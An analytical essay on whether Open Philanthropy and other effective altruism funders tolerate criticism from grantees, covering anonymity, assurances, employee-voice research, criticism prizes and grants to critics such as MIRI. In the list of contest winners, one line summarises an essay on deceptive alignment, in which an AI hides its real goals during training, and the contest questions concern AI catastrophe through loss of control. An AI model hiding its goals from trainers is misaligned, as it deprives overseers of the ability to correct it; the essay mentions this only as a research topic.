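In January 2023, about ten effective altruists calling themselves ConcernedEAs posted *Doing EA Better*, a critique of the movement more than 20,000 words long. Most of them had precarious, grant-dependent jobs or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They stayed anonymous because they thought speaking openly would put their careers and future funding at significant risk.

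The group thought the movement was very open to what they called shallow critiques, such as an argument for rating some intervention 12 percent higher, but much less open to deep critiques, which suggest that a basic approach is wrong or criticize prominent people. In *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, an extract they posted separately, they accepted that funders who said they valued pluralism meant it, but found it hard to trust them to keep their word. Few if any deep critiques seemed to get funding, and grantmakers seemed to have similar backgrounds and opinions. Some grantmakers had also publicly dismissed scientific work because the people doing it weren't "value-aligned" enough, which made the group ask what grantmakers said in private.

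The public dismissals are the strongest of this evidence, because a grantmaker who wanted to look open-minded would have avoided them, though the group gave no names. The shortage of funded critiques is harder to interpret. Funders may be rejecting such proposals out of hostility, the proposals may be weak, or people may have stopped submitting them because they expect rejection.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied in the comments. *All of Holden Karnofsky's Comments + Replies* preserves the opening of his reply, in which he wrote that Open Philanthropy tried to judge potential grantees on their accomplishments and proposals, without penalizing them for beliefs it disagreed with. He understood that this was hard to trust. If someone's work suited only one funder, he was "(regretfully) sympathetic" to the feeling that their situation was fragile and called for a lot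 of care. Even so, he believed that this shouldn't be a major concern with Open Philanthropy, and that people were much more likely to miss out on funding for a lack of output, or of proposals that fit its goals, than for expressing opinions it disagreed with.

Karnofsky's reply is more than an invitation, because it describes how the funder makes decisions, but it promises less than a worried grantee might think. Suppose that 100 critics apply to a funder, which rejects 70 because their projects don't fit and another 5 because of what they said. Poor fit is then fourteen times as common a reason for rejection as criticism, so Karnofsky's comparison would be true of this funder. Yet the funder would have rejected one in six of the 30 critics whose projects were good enough to fund because of their criticism. (These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Open Philanthropy rejected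 anybody this way.) The reply was also about beliefs, so a grantee who planned to accuse Open Philanthropy of mishandling a conflict of interest would have learned little about how it would react.

A commenter called A.C. Skraeling answered with a parody of Karnofsky's reply in "plain English". In the part on anonymity, the parody Karnofsky admits that his promises don't count for much and then says, "trust me anyway!" Skraeling also complained that Karnofsky had asked for more specific proposals while ignoring those he had already received. The forum's moderators banned Skraeling for a month for rephrasing somebody's statement as an insulting thing the person clearly hadn't said, and mentioned earlier warnings. The ban was for manners and didn't come from a funder, but onlookers who already believed that the movement punished its critics had seen someone banned after mocking a funder's assurance.

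The parody was unfair in one respect. Karnofsky admitted that people with only one possible funder had reason to be careful, when he could have written that nobody had anything to worry about. That admission was unflattering to a funder as dominant as his, and it makes the rest of his reply a little more believable.

ConcernedEAs wrote in the comments that they would probably stay anonymous until they saw costly signals, not just promises from influential people, that public deep critiques wouldn't damage people's careers, funding or social prospects. They thought the most important step was to bring a much wider range of views into the bodies that decide on grants and hiring.

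### Whether an assurance can tell a grantee anything

The case for ignoring assurances altogether has four premises:

- Tolerant and intolerant funders both benefit from looking tolerant.
- Giving an assurance costs neither of them anything.
- A grantee can't check whether the funder is keeping its word, because a rejection looks much the same whatever caused it.
- A funder that breaks its word therefore gets away with it.

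If all of these are true, both types of funder are equally likely to give the assurance. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so hearing the assurance should not change a grantee's belief about which type the funder is.

*Why People Use Burner Accounts*, a forum post about people who criticize under throwaway names, applied similar reasoning to rumors of blacklists. Its writer saw little use in asking an organization whether it kept one, because an organization that did would be very unlikely to say yes. Asking might also get the writer labeled a troublemaker.

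A public statement that criticism is welcome gives critics something to quote. If a critic could show that Open Philanthropy had rejected them because of their criticism, Karnofsky's words would make the rejection look much worse. Critics can rarely show this, so the statement gives them little protection against the funder. It may protect them more against intermediaries, even if it is no evidence of tolerance. A junior researcher whose supervisor says that a paper will anger Open Philanthropy can point to what its co-founder wrote. The supervisor may not believe Karnofsky, but will find it harder to present a guess about the funder as the funder's policy.

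A false assurance could also damage the funder's reputation, contrary to the premise that it loses nothing by breaking its word. The expected damage depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose that being exposed would do a funder $5 million worth of harm. If one act of retaliation in a hundred comes to light, the expected cost of each is $50,000, which a large funder may hardly notice. If one in five comes to light, it is $1 million. A funder that wants people to believe its assurances should therefore make retaliation easier to detect, for example by giving written reasons for rejections.

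A third objection is that a funder's silence about criticism would be a bad sign. This is correct, and it contradicts the claim that assurances carry no information. If a grantee would trust a funder less for staying silent, they must trust it at least slightly more for saying it welcomes criticism, because otherwise their trust could only go down. The gain is very small when nearly every funder says this, as in the earlier example.

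So the four premises are slightly too strong. An assurance deserves more weight when it names the kind of criticism the grantee has in mind, comes from someone with authority over the decision, and concerns something outsiders could check. Karnofsky certainly had the authority, but his reply covered disagreement and not accusations of misconduct, and outsiders had little way of checking it.

Assurances that criticism is welcome can also do harm. ConcernedEAs asked effective altruists to stop deflecting criticism by saying how much the movement loves it. Some reviewers of "Democratising Risk" had done this.

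Open Philanthropy's staff seem to have agreed that saying criticism was welcome wasn't enough. According to *EA Funds organisational update*, they proposed steps to make EA Funds, a smaller grantmaker that Open Philanthropy supported, more visibly independent of it. One hoped-for benefit was that people would be more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy. A funder that didn't tolerate criticism would have had little reason to suggest this.

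### Anonymous channels

Anonymous feedback reduces the chance that a funder intolerant of criticism could identify and punish a critic, so it doesn't require grantees to think better of the funder.

In the earlier example, speaking had an expected cost of $80,000, and an invitation barely reduced it. If the grantee comments anonymously and the funder has only a one in twenty chance of working out who wrote the comment, the expected cost falls to $4,000. Even for a grantee who was certain that the funder was intolerant, it would be $10,000.

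In its early days, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy later grew, ran a public online forum where grant applicants could ask questions and criticize it anonymously. GiveWell's *Anonymity rocks* (2007) describes one applicant's complaint that a staff member came across as nasty. The staff member thought the applicant was being hypersensitive and was ready to dismiss the complaint, but first asked for examples. The applicant gave good ones, and the staff member admitted to having been wrong. The staff member thought nothing would have come of the complaint in a traditional survey, because nobody could have asked a follow-up question.

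This is one small case, and GiveWell's account of it reflects well on GiveWell, but it shows that a funder can learn from a critic who doesn't trust it. One reader commented that they had often longed to tell a funder its process was flawed without fear of "reprisal."

The applicant was lucky that the complaint was about a curt staff member, who is presumably curt with many people. Other complaints identify whoever makes them. If a grantee writes that an officer promised a two-year renewal in March and offered six months in June, the officer knows immediately who wrote it, and the expected cost of speaking goes back up to $80,000. If four grantees could have written the complaint and the funder guesses at random, the expected cost is $20,000, and an intolerant funder would blame somebody who never complained three times out of four.

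Grantees can protect themselves by leaving out details, but the details are usually what make a complaint useful. A complaint such as "Communication about renewals could be clearer" is safe but nearly useless. In a comment on Whitaker's *The EA community does not own its donors' money* (2023), someone who had worked as a funder wrote that even anonymous surveys don't reveal what grantees really think, because most people with a very specific criticism can't say much without making it obvious who they are.

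The same commenter thought that Open Philanthropy welcomed criticism better than almost any other philanthropy, but that people were intimidated anyway. The commenter's example was Open Philanthropy's Regranting Challenge, which had given $70 million to the Gates Foundation, whose endowment was $55 billion. The grant might have been sensible, but it was the kind of decision people would normally question. The only criticism of the program the commenter had seen came from another funder, who didn't depend on Open Philanthropy for money.

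The credibility of an invitation also depends on who collects the criticism. In 2018 Open Philanthropy used its own grantee survey, loosely modeled on the Grantee Perception Report, which the nonprofit Center for Effective Philanthropy runs for foundations. Grantees had to trust Open Philanthropy not to look for clues about who had written what. An outside organization could collect the answers, remove identifying details and pass on only complaints that several grantees shared, but the funder would then miss any serious complaint that only one grantee could make.

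Levine's wording left open whether the survey only allowed anonymity or required it. Requiring it is safer because, when signing is optional, grantees with positive feedback have every reason to sign, so an unsigned form starts to look like a complaint.

Critics' anonymity also hides funders' good behavior. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high* says that an excellent reply to one anonymous critic would have meant much more if the critic had used their own name. A polite reply to a pseudonym doesn't show how a funder treats people it could punish. If all of a tolerant funder's critics stay anonymous, it can never build the record of fair treatment that would persuade them to use their names.

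### Research on managers and employees

Nobody seems to have measured whether a funder's openness makes grantees more candid, but researchers have long studied a similar question about managers and employees. They use the term "voice" for an employee's choice to tell someone with authority how the organization could work better, even if that challenges current practice.

In *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, Detert and Burris (2007) studied a restaurant chain. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts about their general manager's behavior and their own willingness to speak up, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months. Both studies measured managers' openness and their transformational leadership, a style in which managers try to inspire people to pursue change. In the first study, both were associated with employees speaking up more. In the second, which controlled for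 how much people had spoken up before, only openness was.

The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a detailed summary of the research, leadership explained an additional 6 percent of the variation in how much employees spoke up in the first study and 2 percent in the second. If managers' openness alone accounted for that 2 percent, about 55 percent of employees with a more open manager than most would speak up more than the typical employee, compared with 45 percent of those with a less open manager.

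Detert and Burris distinguished managers who say they have an open door from managers whose behavior welcomes input, and they studied the behavior, as employees perceived it. Even the modest effects they found are therefore not evidence that a welcoming paragraph on a funder's website would have the same effect. A grantee who talks to a program officer a few times a year also has much less behavior to judge by than a cook who works with the same manager every week.

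Newer studies have mixed findings. *Leader behaviors to improve teamwork during interprofessional rounds in the NICU* found that, in a neonatal intensive care unit, leaders' teamwork behavior explained about 3.5 percent of the variation in how much staff reported speaking up. But *Organizational adaptation to working from home in a crisis situation (COVID-19)* found that employees with more open leaders felt safer but didn't speak up more. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the link between leaders' openness and employees' sense of safety was 0.36, while the link between openness and making suggestions was only 0.02. For raising problems, which is closer to criticizing a funder, the link was -0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance.

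The same study found that people who made more suggestions later rated their leaders as more open, or at least that the data fit this causal direction better than the reverse. If so, some of the link in other studies may exist because employees decide that a boss is open after speaking up without being harmed. Grantees who have never criticized their funder wouldn't have had that experience.

Detert and Burris suspected that the effect they found was near the minimum, because restaurant workers who feared one manager could take their skills to "the store down the street." AI safety grantees mostly have nowhere similar to go, so a funder's openness may matter more to them. But having more to lose could also make them harder to reassure. In the second restaurant study, openness was more strongly linked to speaking up among shift managers with better performance ratings. If grantees are similar,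 a funder that seems approachable will hear mainly from the groups it already rates highly, and may conclude that everyone feels free to talk.

None of these results shows that speaking up was safe, because they only cover whether people spoke up. A manager who seemed friendly but didn't tolerate criticism could get people to speak up and then punish them for it.

Employees deciding whether to speak up also consider leaders above their own boss. For *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, Detert and Trevino (2010) interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational. When explaining why speaking up seemed risky or futile, the interviewees mentioned leaders two to five levels above them nearly as often as they mentioned their immediate bosses. Similarly, a grantee may believe a program officer who says criticism is welcome and still worry about the chief executive or the donor who funds the grants.

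## Prizes for criticism

Some funders have offered to pay for criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave out $225,000 for essays challenging its beliefs about AI. Two other groups had announced prizes for criticism the year before.

The prize costs an intolerant funder the same $225,000 as a tolerant one. It was also a small sum for Open Philanthropy, which committed $168 million to AI safety work the following year. As with Spence's workers, a grantee can learn about the funder's tolerance from the prize only if giving it hurts an intolerant funder more. That depends on whom the funder has to reward and for saying what, which the funder usually controls because it sets the question, picks the judges and chooses the winners.

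Prizes also don't make up for the risk of retaliation. Open Philanthropy's contest drew 135 entries, so the average entry earned about $1,700. In the earlier example, a group that got most of its $1 million budget from one funder had an expected loss of $40,000 from publishing a critical post. People who fear retaliation will probably enter only if the question seems safe or they can stay anonymous.

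### The AI Worldviews Contest

*Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) asked entrants to address one of two questions. The first was how likely somebody was to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, by 2043. The second was how likely humanity was to suffer an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, if one arrived by 2070.

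Of the four targets of criticism, the contest covered only Open Philanthropy's beliefs about AI, and only two of those. An essay arguing that the funder had made bad grants, mishandled a conflict of interest or relied on the wrong donor would not have been eligible. The contest is therefore evidence about the kind of criticism that funders find easiest to tolerate.

The judges were all Open Philanthropy employees, and their names were secret so that entrants couldn't tailor their essays to one person's opinions. Entrants knew that the judges' estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent on the first question and from 5 to 50 percent on the second. Because the judges disagreed so widely, agreeing with one often meant contradicting another, which should have reduced the pressure to agree that Prendergast described. Two-thirds of an essay's score depended on how much it changed a judge's beliefs,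 and the rest on how well it clarified the concepts.

The philosopher David Thorstad asked in the comments for a broader panel. He wrote that a foundation offering a scientific prize would ordinarily put at most one or two of its own people on the jury. Schukraft replied that Open Philanthropy had considered outside judges, but it wanted essays that would update its own thinking, and outsiders would find it harder to represent its point of view. He also worried that the judges might miss an excellent point from someone with a very different worldview because they weren't used to the style. Another commenter, Larks, added that outside judges might reward arguments Open Philanthropy didn't find persuasive, which wouldn't help it. Thorstad answered by distinguishing arguments that are compelling from those Open Philanthropy finds compelling.

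Schukraft's choice makes sense for a funder that wants to learn something useful. But Thorstad's panel would have given grantees better evidence of the funder's tolerance for criticism, because the funder's employees can pass over an essay that annoys them without anyone finding out.

Schukraft, in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed six winning entries:

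- **$50,000:** Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow argued that financial markets don't expect AGI, safe or unsafe, in the next 30 years.
- **$50,000:** Quintin Pope argued that human evolution gives no evidence for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in AI's abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with.
- **$37,500:** David Wheaton put the default chance of deceptive alignment, in which an AI hides its real goals during training, below 1 percent.
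- **$37,500:** Zach Freitas-Groff used classes of comparable cases to get starting estimates for the chance of an AI catastrophe or takeover.
- **$25,000:** Michael Cohen argued that AI that learns by imitation probably poses no existential threat.
- **$25,000:** Alex Bates argued that forecasts of AI risk look different once forecasters account for uncertainty about the numbers they put in.

When a commenter asked how the contest had changed Open Philanthropy's views, Schukraft replied that its staff had no single view, and that people shouldn't think the winning entries had collectively moved the judges' views "a ton." He wasn't surprised that the winners were more skeptical of AI risk than the staff, since the contest sought the best challenges to the staff's views. Another commenter then asked whether any essay had changed any panelist's estimate, and how.

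Schukraft's answer was candid, and it isn't evidence that Open Philanthropy is intolerant of criticism. A tolerant funder can pay for a good argument and still reject it, and the judges said they had sometimes liked an entry for arguing clearly for a conclusion they disagreed with. But a grantee can't point to any decision that the contest changed.

Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's AI worldview. Open Philanthropy hadn't funded the tournament, but it had recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research two months after the tournament ended. This is somewhat better evidence than the essay prizes because a grantee with millions of dollars at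 stake published an unwelcome result and got a bonus. But the institute was reporting what forecasters believed about AI, not accusing its funder of anything.

### Two contests from 2022

Open Philanthropy's contest was a replacement for one that had collapsed. In September 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker that spent money from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for changing its mind about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, published the fund's current estimates and the changes that would earn a prize:

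| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2070 would lead to catastrophe through loss of control | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

The fund published its thresholds in advance and set most of them in both directions, which gave it less room to favor the criticism it liked. But only the fund could say whether an essay had persuaded it, and saying yes could cost it $1.5 million. Beckstead and colleagues admitted that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would acknowledge that the spending was a mistake.

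The fund therefore added an outside check. A forecasting company, Good Judgment Inc., would choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel thought an entry deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the fund would pay at least $200,000 anyway, for up to one entry per claim. An intolerant funder would dislike this arrangement much more than a tolerant one, because it could end up paying for a critique it hated. The fund kept final discretion over all the prizes, so the promise wasn't a guarantee, but neither of the other contests had anything as convincing.

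Nobody found out whether the fund's contest would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy in November and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably never be paid. *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2022) announced a replacement so that entrants' work wouldn't go to waste. Open Philanthropy's contest had no thresholds and no outside panel, so it was a weaker signal of tolerance than the one it replaced, but it did pay out.

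The Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, also in 2022, had a much wider scope. Lizka, finm and jtm (2022), in *Pre-announcing a contest for critiques and red teaming*, thought that good criticism of effective altruism was valuable enough that people should produce more of it. (These are forum usernames, and Lizka worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism.) They wanted work that was critical, important, novel and constructive, and they welcomed evaluations of organizations. In *Announcing a contest* (2022), they planned to give out $100,000, and perhaps another $100,000 for work likely to change the movement's course very significantly.

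The judges gave $120,000 to 31 of the 341 entries and did not award the extra $100,000. One $5,000 prize went to Nuño Sempere's review of the $200 million Open Philanthropy had spent on criminal justice reform, which he judged a worse use of money than its global health grants. Another went to a critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and judges with ties to the center recused themselves. Criticism of grant decisions could therefore win, but Open Philanthropy wasn't running this contest, so the result is weak evidence of how its own officers would receive Sempere's next application.

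| | Future Fund prize | Criticism and Red Teaming Contest | AI Worldviews Contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Three estimates about AI | Ideas, organizations and practices in effective altruism | Two questions about AI |
| Judges | The funder, plus an outside panel that could add winners | A panel the organizers picked | The funder's employees |
| Payout | Probably nothing | $120,000 to 31 entries | $225,000 to six entries |
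| Reported effect | None | GiveWell accepted part of a criticism | The judges' views didn't move much |

GiveWell held its own Change Our Mind Contest that autumn and awarded $1,000 to an entry arguing that GiveWell's estimate of the benefits of deworming should take more account of how they fade. GiveWell agreed. Making that change earlier would have redirected between $2 million and $8 million in grants.

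### Whether contests reward only shallow criticism

Many critics of the 2022 contest thought it paid people for suggesting small improvements and ignored those who said something basic was wrong. *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, by ConcernedEAs, gives the good example of a pseudonymous entry which warned that the movement had a blind spot about conflicts of interest, particularly over money from Bankman-Fried. The entry won nothing, and his company collapsed within weeks of the results.

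The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* while the contest was still open. He praised the organizers for paying for public criticism at all, but he thought they wanted superficial critiques that stayed within the movement's way of thinking and let everyone feel good about having asked. A reader who returned to the post after the collapse complained that the top prizes had gone to long, neatly formatted essays with incremental suggestions on familiar topics.

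The losing entry argued that reliance on a very rich donor would distort the movement's judgment, and that a careers organization he funded had covered him too favorably. It didn't predict fraud, so it was less prophetic than it now looks. One judge named it in the comments as worth highlighting, but the judges preferred 31 other entries. It criticized the conduct of the movement's institutions and the movement's relationship with a major donor, the subjects a grantee would be most afraid to raise.

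Some fairly deep criticism did win prizes. Michael Nielsen got $5,000 for an essay that described "EA judo", the habit of answering a valid criticism by saying it only makes effective altruism stronger. Mowshowitz's attack on the contest itself won $1,000, though many judges disagreed with it.

The criteria probably hurt deep criticism even if the judges weren't hostile to it. One judge suspected that the more an entry challenged the movement's foundations, the less likely it was to make crisp recommendations, because doing both takes a lot of work. If so, a contest that asks for constructive criticism will tend to favor smaller complaints. Chris Leong had also warned the organizers, in the comments on Lizka and colleagues' first post, that the more strongly someone disagrees with you, the more their criticism looks like bad faith. Sempere's essay may be an example. At least one judge thought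 his section on why Open Philanthropy had made the criminal justice grants was too speculative and insinuated too much. The judge may have been right, but outsiders can rarely do more than speculate about a funder's motives, so people who criticize a funder's conduct will often face this objection.

Three of the seven $5,000 prizes went to critiques of particular organizations, and two of those three winners used anonymous accounts. This suggests that the prizes didn't remove people's fear of criticizing organizations under their own names.

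*How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023) makes a different objection, that effective altruists "patted themselves on the back" for holding an essay competition and left everything that might have made a difference as it was. This objection would apply even if the deepest essay had won. In February 2022, Cremer had spent an hour in the office of William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, arguing for reforms such as conflict-of-interest reporting, rewards for whistleblowers and more democratic control of grants. Nothing came of her suggestions. ConcernedEAs thought such contests were very valuable, but also asked people not to treat them as proof that somebody was dealing with criticism.

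Cremer was judging the movement by whether it adopted her own proposals, which is a demanding test, and GiveWell's response shows that some criticism did have an effect. But her objection suggests that a grantee should check what a funder does after paying for criticism. A funder can easily pay for an essay and then carry on as before, while giving up some control over grants would be a much larger concession. She also quoted a private message from someone who said they had tried to point out problems, and that "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded." The message doesn't identify the funder or give any evidence, so it doesn't establish that anyone retaliated, but if the story is true, an essay contest would not have helped this person.

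The best defense of contests is that they bring out work nobody would otherwise do. Porby, an entrant in the Future Fund's competition, commented under Schukraft's announcement that they almost certainly wouldn't have written their entry without the prize or some other financial incentive. They wrote it in addition to doing all their work under a part-time AI safety grant. In the same thread, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that contests add much good work overall, especially after subtracting what the entrants would have done anyway. Porby's experience is only one case, and porby also noticed that a later prize gave them a reason to keep an idea secret so that their entry would seem more original.

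If contests bring out a lot of new work, that mainly shows they are useful to funders. Even a funder that punished its critics could benefit from 135 essays on when AGI will arrive.

### Yudkowsky's dispute with Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invited people to show that he was wrong about Open Philanthropy. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), he wrote that the funder had for years overestimated how long powerful AI would take to arrive and underestimated the chance that it would destroy humanity, and that these beliefs had controlled its grants. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI's chances of funding depended on roughly those views. He asked whether, before ChatGPT's release, people with more alarming views had ever had real power over substantial funding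 or over which ideas the funder promoted. He said evidence that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissenting discussion or kept inviting dissenters to parties would not change his mind.

Under the definition of tolerance used here, a funder that denies someone money because it thinks they are wrong about AI isn't necessarily retaliating. But Yudkowsky's standard is useful for judging prizes, because a funder can use an essay contest to pay people for dissent without giving them any say over grants.

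His original post doesn't mention the contest, but a comment that appears to be his does, on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The commenter wrote that Open Philanthropy had predictably given all the prize money to people arguing for later AGI and lower risk, although the truth lay in the other direction. He called these "two Stalins" critiques, after the joke about a dissident who dares to complain that the country needs two Stalins. He thought the funder wanted to look daring while holding opinions that weren't extreme enough, and that it rewarded disagreement that pushed it further toward respectability.

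He seems to be right about the direction of the winning essays, since Schukraft also described them as more skeptical of AI risk than the staff. How much we can infer about the judges from this depends on what people submitted. If half of the good entries had argued for more alarm and half for less, the chance that all six winners would argue for less would be 1 in 64. If 80 percent of the good entries had argued for less, it would be about 1 in 4. Open Philanthropy hasn't said how the 135 entries divided.

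It is also unclear whether Open Philanthropy was more uncomfortable with essays arguing that the risk from AI is low or with essays arguing that it is high. A funder that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety might well dislike hearing that AI is fairly safe, because that would mean it had wasted much of the money. On that view, the judges rewarded the essays that most threatened their program. Yudkowsky thinks reassuring essays were easy to welcome because they made the funder look open-minded and sensible to outsiders. A grantee who can't tell which view is correct can't tell whether awarding the prizes was uncomfortable for Open Philanthropy.

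Nobody who answered Yudkowsky seems to have addressed his point about the contest. On the Effective Altruism Forum, they mostly disputed his history. Toby Ord reported that eight researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute wrote down their expectations in 2017, and that their middle estimate for AGI was 2034, much earlier than in the views Yudkowsky attributed to "Oxford EAs". On LessWrong, a commenter thought that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky had described. That would answer his question about control of funding, but it is only the commenter's impression.

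Others argued about the superforecasters, whom Yudkowsky suspected of leaning toward what Open Philanthropy wanted to hear. One commenter replied that in 2022 the superforecasters had expected the largest AI training runs of 2030 to cost $100 million, while a 2020 Open Philanthropy report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025. If they had been trying to please the funder, they would have predicted faster progress. This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's suspicion. It also means that the challenge for which Open Philanthropy paid $75,000 was badly wrong about some of the facts, though that doesn't count against the funder's tolerance of criticism.

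### A bonus for grantees who change the funder's mind

Contests mostly attract people who are free to write essays for strangers. In reply to Open Philanthropy's 2018 advice, Ben proposed a bonus for criticism, aimed at grantees, with a public list of past awards. The bonus would be small but more than symbolic, and could be larger for criticism that was more useful.

The bonus has two advantages over an essay prize as a signal. The funder doesn't choose the question, so a grantee could win for criticizing a grant decision or even the funder's conduct. Each award also requires the funder to admit publicly that it was wrong, which would hurt an intolerant funder much more than the payment.

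The prize money would matter little. A 10 percent chance of a $20,000 bonus would be worth $2,000 to a grantee, against the $40,000 expected loss in the earlier example. But if the same grantee concluded from the list of past awards that their chance of losing an $800,000 grant was 4 percent instead of 5, their expected loss would fall by $8,000. Because most of the benefit would come from the list, the funder would need to say exactly what each grantee had criticized. A list of awards for spotting confusing forms would not reassure grantees who had serious complaints.

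Ben guessed that Open Philanthropy had already considered something similar and thought it would either fail to create the right incentives or work so well that grantees would chase the bonus itself. Grantees might invent disagreements that an officer would enjoy conceding, or hold back an objection until they could get credit for it. A critic who was right but failed to persuade anyone would get nothing.

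The staff member answered that the rewards would take work and that Open Philanthropy often wanted feedback on smaller matters. Ben replied that a large change in incentives would also affect ordinary conversations between funder and grantee. That seems plausible, since a grantee who has seen someone rewarded for pointing out a strategic mistake will probably worry less about complaining that a renewal is late. The concern about work is harder to dismiss, because somebody would have to decide which grantee deserved credit for each change of mind, and the funder would still have to work with the grantees who lost.

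Of Open Philanthropy's prizes, the $75,000 award to the Forecasting Research Institute came closest to Ben's idea. Open Philanthropy publicly rewarded an existing grantee for challenging its views, but it didn't say that the challenge had changed its mind.

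## Funding known critics

In the earlier worked example, a grant to a harsh public critic reassured the grantee far more than an invitation did. But when funders describe their own tolerance, they may count as critics people who disagree with them about AI, people who criticize somebody else, or people who started criticizing after they received the money.

Under a stricter version of the signal, a grant counts only if the critic had publicly criticized the funder itself before the funder decided on the grant, and the funder could comfortably have said no.

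### What each condition rules out

If the criticism came after the grant, the funder may not have known it was paying a critic. Leaving the grant in place afterward is only slight evidence of tolerance, since taking back promised money is awkward for any funder and people would notice. Renewal is a better test, because an intolerant funder can let a grant lapse without explaining itself.

If a grantee has complained only in private, the officer who approved the grant may never have heard about it. A private complaint also doesn't damage the funder's reputation and may even save it some embarrassment, so even a fairly intolerant funder can be gracious about one.

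The condition about the target of the criticism excludes grants made as a hedge. A funder that is unsure of its views on AI has a reason to pay for some work by people who disagree with them, whether or not it tolerates criticism of itself.

The last condition excludes grants that the funder could hardly refuse. The funder may owe a final payment under an old agreement, an outside panel may have picked the recipient, or the critic may run the only group doing work the funder badly needs.

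### Muehlhauser's hundreds of dissenters

In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Open Philanthropy handled AI governance and policy, tried to correct what he saw as misconceptions about the organization's grants. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that it was fine and normal for grantees to disagree with Open Philanthropy. He said it had funded hundreds of people who had major disagreements with fundamental premises of its work on global catastrophic risks, including some who doubted that AI posed such risks, and he linked to an example.

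In the same post, Muehlhauser also wrote that grantees often disagreed with one another and sometimes pushed for nearly opposite policies. He said several regularly criticized leading AI companies in their official communications, and he thought such criticism was too rare.

None of this is criticism of Open Philanthropy's grants or conduct. When some readers seemed to doubt how common it was for grantees to criticize AI companies, Muehlhauser posted more examples that a colleague had collected. A commenter questioned whether a couple of the people listed were grantees. The colleague checked again and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, the publication two of them wrote for. The mistake did little harm to Muehlhauser's argument, but a list of tolerated critics should probably include a grant and a date for each name.

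Muehlhauser's statement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy tolerates disagreement about AI. An intolerant funder might fund two or three dissenters for show, but hardly hundreds. Some of them may have kept their doubts to themselves when they applied, and he didn't say how many people Open Philanthropy had funded altogether. Even so, a researcher who thinks the danger from AI is overblown has much less to fear from saying so than senior scholars' warnings about "Democratising Risk" suggested.

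Muehlhauser also wrote that people can't tell from a rejection why Open Philanthropy turned them down, and that most guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. This is a fair warning to rejected critics who suspect retaliation, but it also means that outsiders can't rule retaliation out.

In his reply, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, took Muehlhauser to be claiming that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it. That is a stronger claim than Muehlhauser had made, but Habryka agreed that it seemed true. He thought it was much less true of Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money. Habryka had little reason to flatter anyone, since he was arguing with Muehlhauser at the time and Lightcone had lost its funding from Good Ventures. His agreement is therefore better evidence than a similar statement from Open Philanthropy's staff.

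### Cases with dates

Open Philanthropy has made grants to MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky has sharply attacked the funder. It made the first, for $500,000, in August 2016, despite what it called "strong reservations" about MIRI's research. Its technical advisers had reviewed MIRI's recent results, eight outside academics had reviewed some of them, and one staff member had spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. The advisers thought an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might have produced about as much in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

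Open Philanthropy criticized MIRI, its grantee, more than MIRI criticized it. The grant shows that Open Philanthropy would fund people whose work it doubted and who were unusually pessimistic about AI. Open Philanthropy counted the pessimism in MIRI's favor because it wanted some people in the field to study how standard approaches could go wrong. But it also gave MIRI credit for sharing its values, especially effective altruism, an advantage that a critic from outside the movement wouldn't have had.

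MIRI came closer to criticizing the funder when it predicted, before the reviews, that the reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for enough discussion. MIRI doubted that the process could measure what Open Philanthropy wanted to know. Open Philanthropy reported the prediction in its public explanation of the grant, with links to the prediction and to MIRI's later comments on the reviews.

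The next year, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) attributes the increase largely to an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of one MIRI result, and says the funder was still skeptical of the research overall. A public objection to how Open Philanthropy judged its grantees therefore didn't prevent a large increase in funding. But the objection was polite and concerned method, so a grantee planning to accuse the funder of dishonesty can't infer much from it.

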